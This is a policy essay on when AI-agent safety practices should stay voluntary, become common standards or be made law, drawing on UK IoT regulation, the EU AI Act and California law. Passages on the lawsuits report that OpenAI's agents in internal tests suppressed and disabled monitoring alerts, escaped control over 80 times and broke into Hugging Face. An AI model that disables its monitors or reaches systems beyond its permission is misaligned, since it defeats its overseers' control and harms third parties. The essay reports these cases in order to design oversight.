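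Expulsion can make honesty more profitable than cheating. If others discover a cheat with probability *q* during the year and expel it before it earns anything, cheating is worth an average of 3(1 − *q*) million dollars. Honesty is worth $1 million, so it is more profitable only when *q* is above two thirds, and few codes have checks that good. If an expelled company also had to pay $7 million, cheating would be worth an average of 3 − 10*q* million dollars, and a one-in-five chance of discovery would make honesty at least as profitable.

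With a certificate, an auditor checks the company before it gets the benefit, rather than after, so a cheat has to pass the audit first. In the example, a company does better by being honest if fewer than one in three cheats would pass. The problem of auditors who want to please their clients arises here too. A certificate from a lenient auditor makes free riding easier, because customers stop checking the company themselves.

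Lenox and Nash (2003) compared Responsible Care with three other trade-association programmes in *Industry Self-Regulation and Adverse Selection*. Their results suggest that a programme without explicit penalties tends to attract companies that pollute more, because those companies gain most from a better reputation. A forestry programme that was prepared to expel members did not have this problem. The threat of expulsion may therefore improve a code before anyone is expelled, by discouraging companies that don't intend to comply from joining.

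The White House commitment has no such threat. The signatories could add one at their regular meetings, but they would find it awkward to judge one another. There are only six of them, so losing even one would make the commitment look much less like an industry standard, and each company would know that its own case might come next. It would be better for an outside body to decide, using evidence from auditors the companies did not choose, and to publish its reasons.

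Expulsion also needs to have consequences for the company. If Meta or Google left the commitment, most of its customers would probably keep using its products. Large buyers could create consequences by writing the commitment into their contracts, for example by requiring an AI supplier to have passed an audit in the past 12 months. A hospital group that enforced such a clause would give its supplier a stronger reason to comply than a moral obligation. This works for buyers who can switch suppliers, but it does little for third parties, who have no contract to cancel. The Federation of American Scientists' *How AI’s Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers* warns that treating voluntary rules as a permanent solution could leave a decade of commitments with "no enforceable accountability".

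## Deciding when a practice needs a common standard or a law

Audits and the threat of expulsion put pressure on companies that sign a voluntary code, but a company that never signs escapes both. Anyone drafting a code therefore has to decide which practices can stay voluntary, which need a common standard and which need a law.

### Five questions

A drafter can ask the same five questions about any practice:

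1. Does the party that pays for the precaution also gain from it?
2. Can outsiders see whether that party takes it?
3. Does it work only if others adopt it?
4. Do people understand it well enough to specify it?
5. How severe is the harm it prevents, and can anyone reverse that harm?

Suppose a precaution costs a deployer $10,000 a year and prevents $8,000 of losses to the deployer and $40,000 of losses to strangers. The deployer and the strangers together gain $38,000, but the deployer loses $2,000 and has no financial reason to take the precaution. If the deployer had to compensate strangers for 5% of their losses, it would break even (8,000 + 0.05 × 40,000 = 10,000). A right to sue may therefore be enough where victims can find the deployer and prove their case. If victims usually recover less than 5% of their losses, a law may have to require the precaution itself.

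Customers can reward only the precautions they can see, such as an agent asking for approval before each purchase. Only someone with a right of access can check whether a developer monitors its own tests.

Agent identifiers, unlike spending caps, depend on other companies being able to read and check them, so they need a common format.

Some practices are too poorly understood for anyone to write detailed rules for them. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, said in November 2026 that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work for more powerful systems (The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026). A law can still require a result, or require a company to disclose what it did, without prescribing the method.

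Severity matters because compensation comes after the harm, and a court that can order a refund for a coffee grinder still cannot make a leaked medical record secret again.

If the possible harm is small or reversible, voluntary adoption is usually enough when the party that pays for a precaution also benefits from it, or when customers can see the precaution. A practice that depends on other companies needs a common standard. The case for a legal duty is strongest when severe harm falls on people who had no say in the precaution and outsiders cannot see whether anyone took it. A practice can need both a law and a standard. For example, a law might require a mechanism for stopping an agent, while a standard describes how to build that mechanism.

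### Sorting the practices

The table applies the questions to the seven practices of Shavit and colleagues and to incident reporting. A question mark shows a doubtful result.

| Practice | Does the payer gain? | Can outsiders see it? | Does it depend on others? | Can anyone specify it? | Harm if it is missing | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing suitability | Partly | Only if published | No | Partly | Depends on the task | Voluntary; legal duty for sensitive uses (?) |
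| Limits and approval gates | Partly | Customers can | No | Yes | Lost money or data, often for good | Common standard |
| Default behaviours | Mostly | Customers can, over time | No | Poorly | Usually small | Voluntary |
| Legible activity | Partly | Only if shared | When tasks cross companies | Logs yes, reasoning no | Faults go unexplained | Common standard for logs; voluntary for reasoning |
| Automatic monitoring | Partly | No | No | Partly | Severe for the most capable models | Voluntary; legal duty for those models (?) |
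| Attributability | Little | Yes | Yes | Not yet | Victims cannot find the deployer | Common standard; legal duty for high-stakes dealings (?) |
| Interruptibility | Mostly | In products, but not in internal tests | In chains of agents | A basic stop, yes | Severe if harm continues | Legal duty |
| Incident reporting | No | No | Yes | Yes | Others repeat the failure | Legal duty |

Incident reporting is the clearest case for a law, because reporting mainly helps a company's competitors, and outsiders don't know when a company leaves an incident unreported. A law can also easily specify what a company must report and by when.

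The case for a law on interruptibility is less obvious, because most deployers want to be able to stop a faulty agent. But a deployer may hesitate to stop an agent that is earning money while harming strangers. A duty to provide a working way to stop the agent is cheap to meet, and a regulator can test it. Methods for winding down a complicated task gracefully are still too uncertain to require by statute.

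A standard may be enough for approval gates, because customers can see the gates and a court can usually estimate how much money was lost. A standard that large buyers insist on would also make dropping the gates less attractive to a company.

It is unclear whether suitability testing needs a common standard or a law, because the answer depends on the task. An online shop loses money when its refund agent makes mistakes, so it has a reason to test. An employer may hardly notice that its agent rejects good applicants, who bear most of the loss. A law requiring tests makes more sense for the employer, but nobody has established how many test runs are enough. A fixed number might be excessive for a small firm's agent and far too low for a hospital's.

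The harm at stake is a reason to require monitoring by law, but the state of monitoring methods is a reason not to make that law detailed. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that the state's complaint notes OpenAI's own finding that agents inside the company had suppressed monitoring alerts and disabled monitoring. If a rule only required developers to run a monitor, a developer could comply even if its agents could switch the monitor off. A better rule would set a required result, such as the share of planted escape attempts that the monitor must stop.

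The main doubt about requiring identifiers by law is that a law passed now might lock in an unfinished design. Governments could start by accepting identifiers on their own websites, which would give deployers a reason to attach them.

### How a code becomes an obligation

A practice can become hard to avoid long before a parliament votes on it.

Procurement is often the quickest route, because a large customer can refuse to buy an agent that keeps no logs. Evidence from connected devices suggests that demanding customers make a difference. *The State of Vulnerability Disclosure Usage in Global Consumer IoT in 2025* (Panesar, Neve and colleagues, 2026) found that 44 of 48 makers of business devices had a public policy for receiving reports of security flaws, compared with 199 of 491 makers of consumer devices. Customers' demands may not explain the whole gap, since business suppliers may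 also be larger and have more security staff. The consultancy Copper Horse carried out the research, and the IoT Security Foundation, an industry body, published it.

Insurers can charge customers less for taking a precaution. If an agent has a 1% chance each year of causing a $500,000 claim, the expected cost is $5,000 a year. If an approval gate reduces the chance to 0.4%, the expected cost falls to $2,000, and the insurer can offer a discount of up to $3,000. Insurers need claims data to estimate these chances and costs, and there is little for agents. They may also refuse to cover a fault that could affect all their customers on the same day.

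Contracts pass a duty along a supply chain. A bank might require the supplier of its AI agent to report incidents within 24 hours, and the supplier would then need the same promise from the model developer. A third party harmed by the agent usually cannot enforce either promise.

A code can affect the legal position of companies that never signed it. Osborne Clarke, a law firm, says a UK manufacturer can defend itself against a product liability claim by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect when the product went on sale. After the government's 2018 code for connected devices named factory-set passwords as a weakness, a manufacturer could hardly claim that the weakness was unknown. Where the law treats an agent as a product, a code that warned of prompt injection would weaken the same defence. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products sold from 9 December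 2026, expressly includes software.

Under negligence law, by contrast, the injured person has to show that the company was careless. A widely followed code can help show this, but it isn't decisive. A court may find that a whole industry has been careless, or that a precaution in the code made no sense for a particular product.

The most formal routes are a co-regulatory code, such as the EU's for general-purpose models, and a statute requiring the practice. Britain's rules for connected devices went from a voluntary code to a standard and then to a statute.

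### Connected devices in the UK, 2018 to 2025

In 2016 a malicious program called Mirai spread through internet-connected cameras and routers by trying common factory-set usernames and passwords. That October, attackers used about 100,000 of these devices to overwhelm Dyn, a company that helps browsers find websites, which took Twitter, Netflix and PayPal offline. The cameras often kept working normally, so their owners had no reason to complain and the manufacturers had little reason to change.

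The British government published a voluntary Code of Practice for Consumer IoT Security in October 2018, covering everyday objects with an internet connection (the "internet of things", or IoT). It had 13 guidelines and gave priority to three: no universal default passwords, a public contact for reporting security flaws, and timely software updates. The European standards body ETSI built on the code in a technical specification in February 2019 and a full standard, EN 303 645, in June 2020.

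By 2021 only three manufacturers had publicly pledged to follow the code, according to *Regulation of consumer connectable product cyber security* (2021), an assessment by the UK's Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport. That is under 2% of the 170 manufacturers the department expected a law to affect. Of 253 products tested between October 2019 and January 2021, 9.9% had default passwords, and only four had clear information about how long they would receive updates.

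The department's reasons for acting were similar to the concerns behind the five questions. Manufacturers did not bear the losses from attacks on others, buyers could not judge a device's security, and companies that launched first had a competitive advantage. In a survey, most buyers who did not rank security among their main concerns said they assumed it was built in.

Parliament passed the Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act in December 2022. Since 29 April 2024, manufacturers have had to meet requirements based on the code and the ETSI standard, according to the UK Government's *Secure by design*. The table shows these stages alongside the share of consumer device makers worldwide that had a public way to report security flaws. The figures for that share come from Panesar and colleagues and earlier reports in the same series.

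| Year | Stage | Makers with a reporting policy |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Voluntary code | 9.7% |
| 2020 | ETSI standard | 18.9% |
| 2022 | Act passed | 27.1% |
| 2024 | Rules in force | 35.6% |
| 2025 | Second year of the rules | 40.5% |

These figures do not show whether the law sped up adoption. The share rose by about 4.4 percentage points a year between 2018 and 2022, and by about 4.5 between 2022 and 2025. Measured from 2023 instead, the rise is 8.3 points a year, but the researchers greatly expanded their sample that year and the share dropped to 24.0%. Many of the manufacturers may sell nothing in Britain, so 40.5% does not measure compliance with British law.

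Other evidence suggests the law had more effect. One test based on the Act is whether a manufacturer has a policy and states how quickly it will respond. The share of manufacturers that passed more than doubled between 2023 and 2024 and reached 27.7% in 2025. Some new policies mention the Act.

Panesar and colleagues also studied the makers of popular devices sold by large retailers. In Britain, the share with a policy rose from 73% in 2024 to 86% in 2025. In the United States, which has no equivalent national law, it rose from 45% to 78%. Manufacturers may have adopted one policy for every market, in which case the British law also helped American buyers. But the researchers now count at most 15 manufacturers per retailer, which probably removed some obscure ones from the American figure.

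Before the law, DCMS estimated that over ten years a voluntary label would bring a net benefit of £3.7 million, a compulsory label about £1.1 billion and minimum requirements about £6.8 billion. Much of the difference comes from assuming that only 1.8% of manufacturers would use a voluntary label and that compulsory requirements would halve the relevant cybercrime. The response to the code gave some support to the first assumption. The second was much less certain, and the estimate for minimum requirements ranged from £0.4 billion to £16.4 billion.

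Enforcement seems to be the weak point. Manufacturers declare their own compliance and need no outside test, according to InterTradeIreland's *Understanding the UK Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act*. Fines can reach £10 million or 4% of worldwide revenue, according to *New product security regime for smart devices*. However, the regulator, the Office for Product Safety and Standards (OPSS), lists its published actions from October 2025 onwards under construction products and product safety, with no heading for connected devices. It may have settled cases privately, but a manufacturer would not easily find examples of punishment.

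A published policy may also be useless. The household brand Tefal printed a link to its policy in product manuals, but by 2025 the link no longer worked. If a law required agents to have an emergency contact, someone would need to send test messages to check whether anyone answered.

The government made the rules easier to enforce by starting with three fairly specific guidelines out of the 13. A first law for agents could be just as narrow, requiring a working way to stop the agent, a default setting that requires approval before purchases, and a contact for reporting harm.

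### The EU's code of practice and the AI Act

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice came after the law it supports. Since August 2025 the AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, to document their models and have a copyright policy. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also assess and reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The Act presumes systemic risk for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations.

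The Act states these duties in general terms. The code, published in July 2025, describes specific ways to meet them in three chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. A developer that signs the code can show compliance by following it, and the European Commission's AI Office focuses on checking that it does. A developer that doesn't sign has to show that its own methods are adequate, and can expect more questions from the Office.

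Meta declined to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI in 2025, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. The Commission can still find that a company that signed has broken the law. A formal European standard would give developers more certainty, because the AI Act presumes that a company following one complies with the Act's requirements.

The Commission could not fine anyone under these rules for the first year. Its enforcement powers over general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026, according to *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve* (Mills, 2026). Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The possibility of fines gives the code a backing that the White House commitment lacks.

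The Act has no separate category for agents. Its rules for models bind the developer of the model an agent runs on, and its rules for systems depend mainly on what the agent is for. An agent that ranks job applicants is high-risk, while one that handles refunds or buys groceries normally is not. For ordinary agents, the main duty is to tell people they are dealing with AI. This duty took effect on 2 August 2026, and the latest amendments did not delay it (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*).

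Those amendments, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, postponed most high-risk duties by 16 months to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in certain regulated products to August 2028. They also simplify obligations for smaller organisations and widen the bans on harmful uses such as sexual deepfakes, according to ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation*. Raposo, a legal scholar who thinks the Act overregulates high-risk systems, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) and argues that the EU mainly gave itself more time. People who want stricter rules also have reason to dislike the delay, because companies can use agents in hiring for another year before most of the safeguards apply.

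A deployer can take on heavier duties without building anything. Mills notes that a company becomes responsible as a provider if it puts its own brand on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one or repurposes another system for a high-risk use. An employer could do the last of these by buying a general office agent and setting it to rank job applicants. The original supplier might never find out, so a voluntary code should ask suppliers to warn customers which uses would make them providers.

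### State laws and the impasse in Congress

Congress is deadlocked on a national AI safety law, partly over whether it should override state laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed freeze on state AI regulation, and that December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, is the best-known of these laws. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations and places its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger developers must publish a safety framework and follow it, release a report with each new model, and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers. Penalties can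 reach $1 million per violation.

SB 53 lets each company write much of its own framework and penalises companies that don't follow theirs. This partly solves the problem of broken promises, but it also gives companies a reason to promise less, so the state has to watch for frameworks that become vaguer with each revision.

The law would not cover most harm from agents, because it leaves out companies that build agents on someone else's model. Even for the largest developers, its definition of a loss of control includes only incidents that cause death or bodily injury. A break-in that exposed data but injured nobody would qualify only under another part of the definition, such as the part on models that deceive their developers.

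### Whether an agent's autonomy is a defence

California relied on older and broader laws when it sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face break-in. Attorney General Rob Bonta accuses the company of creating a public nuisance by testing dangerous models without enough safeguards, and of misleading the public about its testing (Stanciuc, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*). According to the complaint, OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times in tests. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major laboratory faces.

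The state wants the court to make OpenAI change its conduct, give up profits and pay fines of $2,500 per violation. If the court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, the fines would total $200,000, which would mean little to a company of OpenAI's size. They could be far larger if the court counted every person OpenAI misled. The order to change its conduct probably matters more, because it could require safeguards that the company has so far only promised.

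An earlier case directly concerns whether a company can blame its agents. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a non-profit, sued OpenAI in September under California's computer crime law. As Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) explains, LASST relies on section 1714.46 of the state's Civil Code, in force since January. The section bars defendants who developed, modified or used AI that allegedly caused harm from arguing in their defence that the AI "autonomously caused the harm".

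So in California, an agent's autonomy is not a defence in this kind of civil case. A company can still argue that it could not have foreseen the harm, that something else caused it, or that another party shares the fault. The section also doesn't divide responsibility among developers, deployers and users, any of whom might be a defendant.

The part of the computer crime law that LASST relies on also requires that someone "knowingly" enters a system without permission, and barring one excuse does not prove that OpenAI knew. LASST points out that agents had reached the internet by 26 May, and that OpenAI took the compromised software offline on 5 July and resumed the tests two days later. This may show that the company knew of a danger, but a court could require knowledge of the break-in itself. LASST must also show that it suffered an injury, and it cites the dozens of hours its staff spent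 briefing people about the incident. OpenAI says the suit is completely without merit.

Courts elsewhere may reach a similar result without a special statute. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's suggestion that its website chatbot was responsible for the wrong advice the chatbot gave about a fare, and ordered the airline to compensate the customer.

The LASST case also shows a limit of relying on lawsuits. Hugging Face, the obvious victim, had not sued. A company may decide not to sue because it depends on the developer that harmed it or does not want its own security failures discussed in court, but a regulator can still act.

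### The Paris Call and the Manchester Compact

On 9 November 2026, governments and companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine countries, including France, Japan and the United Kingdom, and nine companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. Early reports listed six countries and ten companies, and the text remained open to new signatures, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı*. Neither list includes the United States, China, Google or Meta.

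Developers promise to disclose their models' abilities and known risks, and to have ways of shutting models down, even during training and internal use. Including internal use is valuable because the 2026 break-ins happened in internal tests. Developers also promise to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", a condition that could let them refuse. Governments promise confidential channels for whistleblowers and recognise that the law should clarify who is responsible for large-scale damage.

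The declaration sets no deadlines or penalties, and the French group CeSIA says it lacks enforcement power, according to *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026). It may be most useful as preparation for common standards, since the signatories agreed to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format and to work towards classifying incidents in the same way.

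Three weeks later Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact" for the G20, the group of large economies that Britain will chair in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four aims: people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts can check how developers manage those risks, and AI serves the public and stays out of the hands of bad actors. The AI Security Institute is to publish details of new international standards for discussion. For now, the Compact is a plan for negotiations and is not binding.

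Britain is also preparing a law, the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, that would apply to some incidents involving AI agents. It would cover data centres and managed IT providers and require them to report serious attacks quickly. The table compares the bill with two schemes already in force.

| Scheme | Who reports | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Developers of the most capable models | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life |
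| EU code of practice | Signatories whose models have systemic risk | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| UK bill (not yet law) | Essential services, data centres and managed IT providers | 24 hours |

None of the three would clearly cover a small company whose shopping agent wrongly spent its customers' money. A voluntary code can fill that gap immediately, and it can use the same time limits so that companies don't have to learn a new system if a law follows.

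### The case for staying voluntary

Companies can agree on a voluntary code quickly. The White House commitment took shape in about a week, while Britain took five and a half years to get from its device code to rules in force. But quick agreement doesn't mean companies will adopt a code quickly, and the device code drew only three pledges. A government can also keep a code in place while it drafts a narrow law.

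Supporters also argue that companies know their own systems best. Companies do hold information that no regulator has, and a rule written without it could be useless. However, Stanciuc reports that OpenAI, by its own account, learned of the Hugging Face attack only when Hugging Face told it days later. A sensible division is for engineers from many companies to help write the technical standard, and for a public body to decide what result the standard must achieve and who may check.

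Fixed costs burden small firms more. A $50,000 audit costs 5% of annual revenue for a firm that earns $1 million, and 0.005% for one that earns $1 billion. Legislators can exempt small firms, as SB 53 largely does, but a payment agent from a five-person company can still empty a customer's account. It would be better to base the main duties on what an agent can do, and to help small firms with free logging software and standard tests.

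The objection about immature methods is the strongest, at least for monitoring and readable reasoning. A detailed law could keep companies using a method long after researchers had found a better one. The objection is much weaker for incident reporting or a basic way to stop an agent, which companies know how to provide. Where methods are still immature, legislators can require companies to publish their results and can set a date for reviewing the rule. ETSI did something similar for devices when it published a specification and then expanded it into a full standard 16 months later.

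Finally, companies warn that strict rules at home will help competitors abroad. Whether they do depends on what the rules cover and how burdensome they are. A rule about products can bind everyone who sells in the country, wherever they are based, and few large companies would abandon a market as big as the EU or California. Companies can more easily escape a rule about internal tests by moving the tests elsewhere. A duty to report accidents is unlikely to affect which country leads in AI, but a long ban on training new models might.

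### The case for law, and where laws fail

A law binds companies that would never sign a code, and these may be the most dangerous ones. It can give inspectors access that a company cannot withdraw, and it can give a legal claim to injured people who have no contract with the company. It also protects careful companies from competitors that save money by skipping precautions.

Laws can take years to take effect, though. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, and it will take full effect only in 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline. When the proposal appeared, hardly anyone used agents built on language models. Legislators can reduce this problem by putting the lasting duty in the statute and the details in standards that experts can update.

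A law may also be poorly enforced. Fines, like the penalties in a voluntary code, deter little if companies expect to escape them, and a regulator without engineers who understand AI agents may catch few offenders. Governments should therefore fund inspectors when they pass the law, and require the regulator to publish how many products it tested and what it found.

Capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the companies it oversees, is a particular danger in an industry where a few companies employ most of the experts. Replying to California's lawsuit, OpenAI offered to help "advance strong, practical safety standards for the entire industry" (Boone quotes its spokesperson). Its experience of the break-in would be useful to anyone writing such standards, but a company in that position has an interest in standards that its own practices already meet or that smaller competitors cannot afford.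 Publishing every company's proposed changes and paying independent researchers and consumer groups to take part would help outsiders spot such self-interest.

Regulators cannot always enforce rules against companies abroad. Panesar and colleagues found a vehicle tracker on Walmart's website with no brand name and no identifiable manufacturer, so a regulator would have had no manufacturer to contact. The British Act deals with such cases partly by making importers and distributors responsible for what they sell. For agents, a law could place similar duties on app stores, payment companies and compute providers, which often have an office in the country even when the developer does not. They could refuse to serve an agent without a known deployer. None of them could do much about someone who downloads an open-weight model and runs it at home, unless the agent needed to make a payment or use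 another service that checks who is responsible for it.
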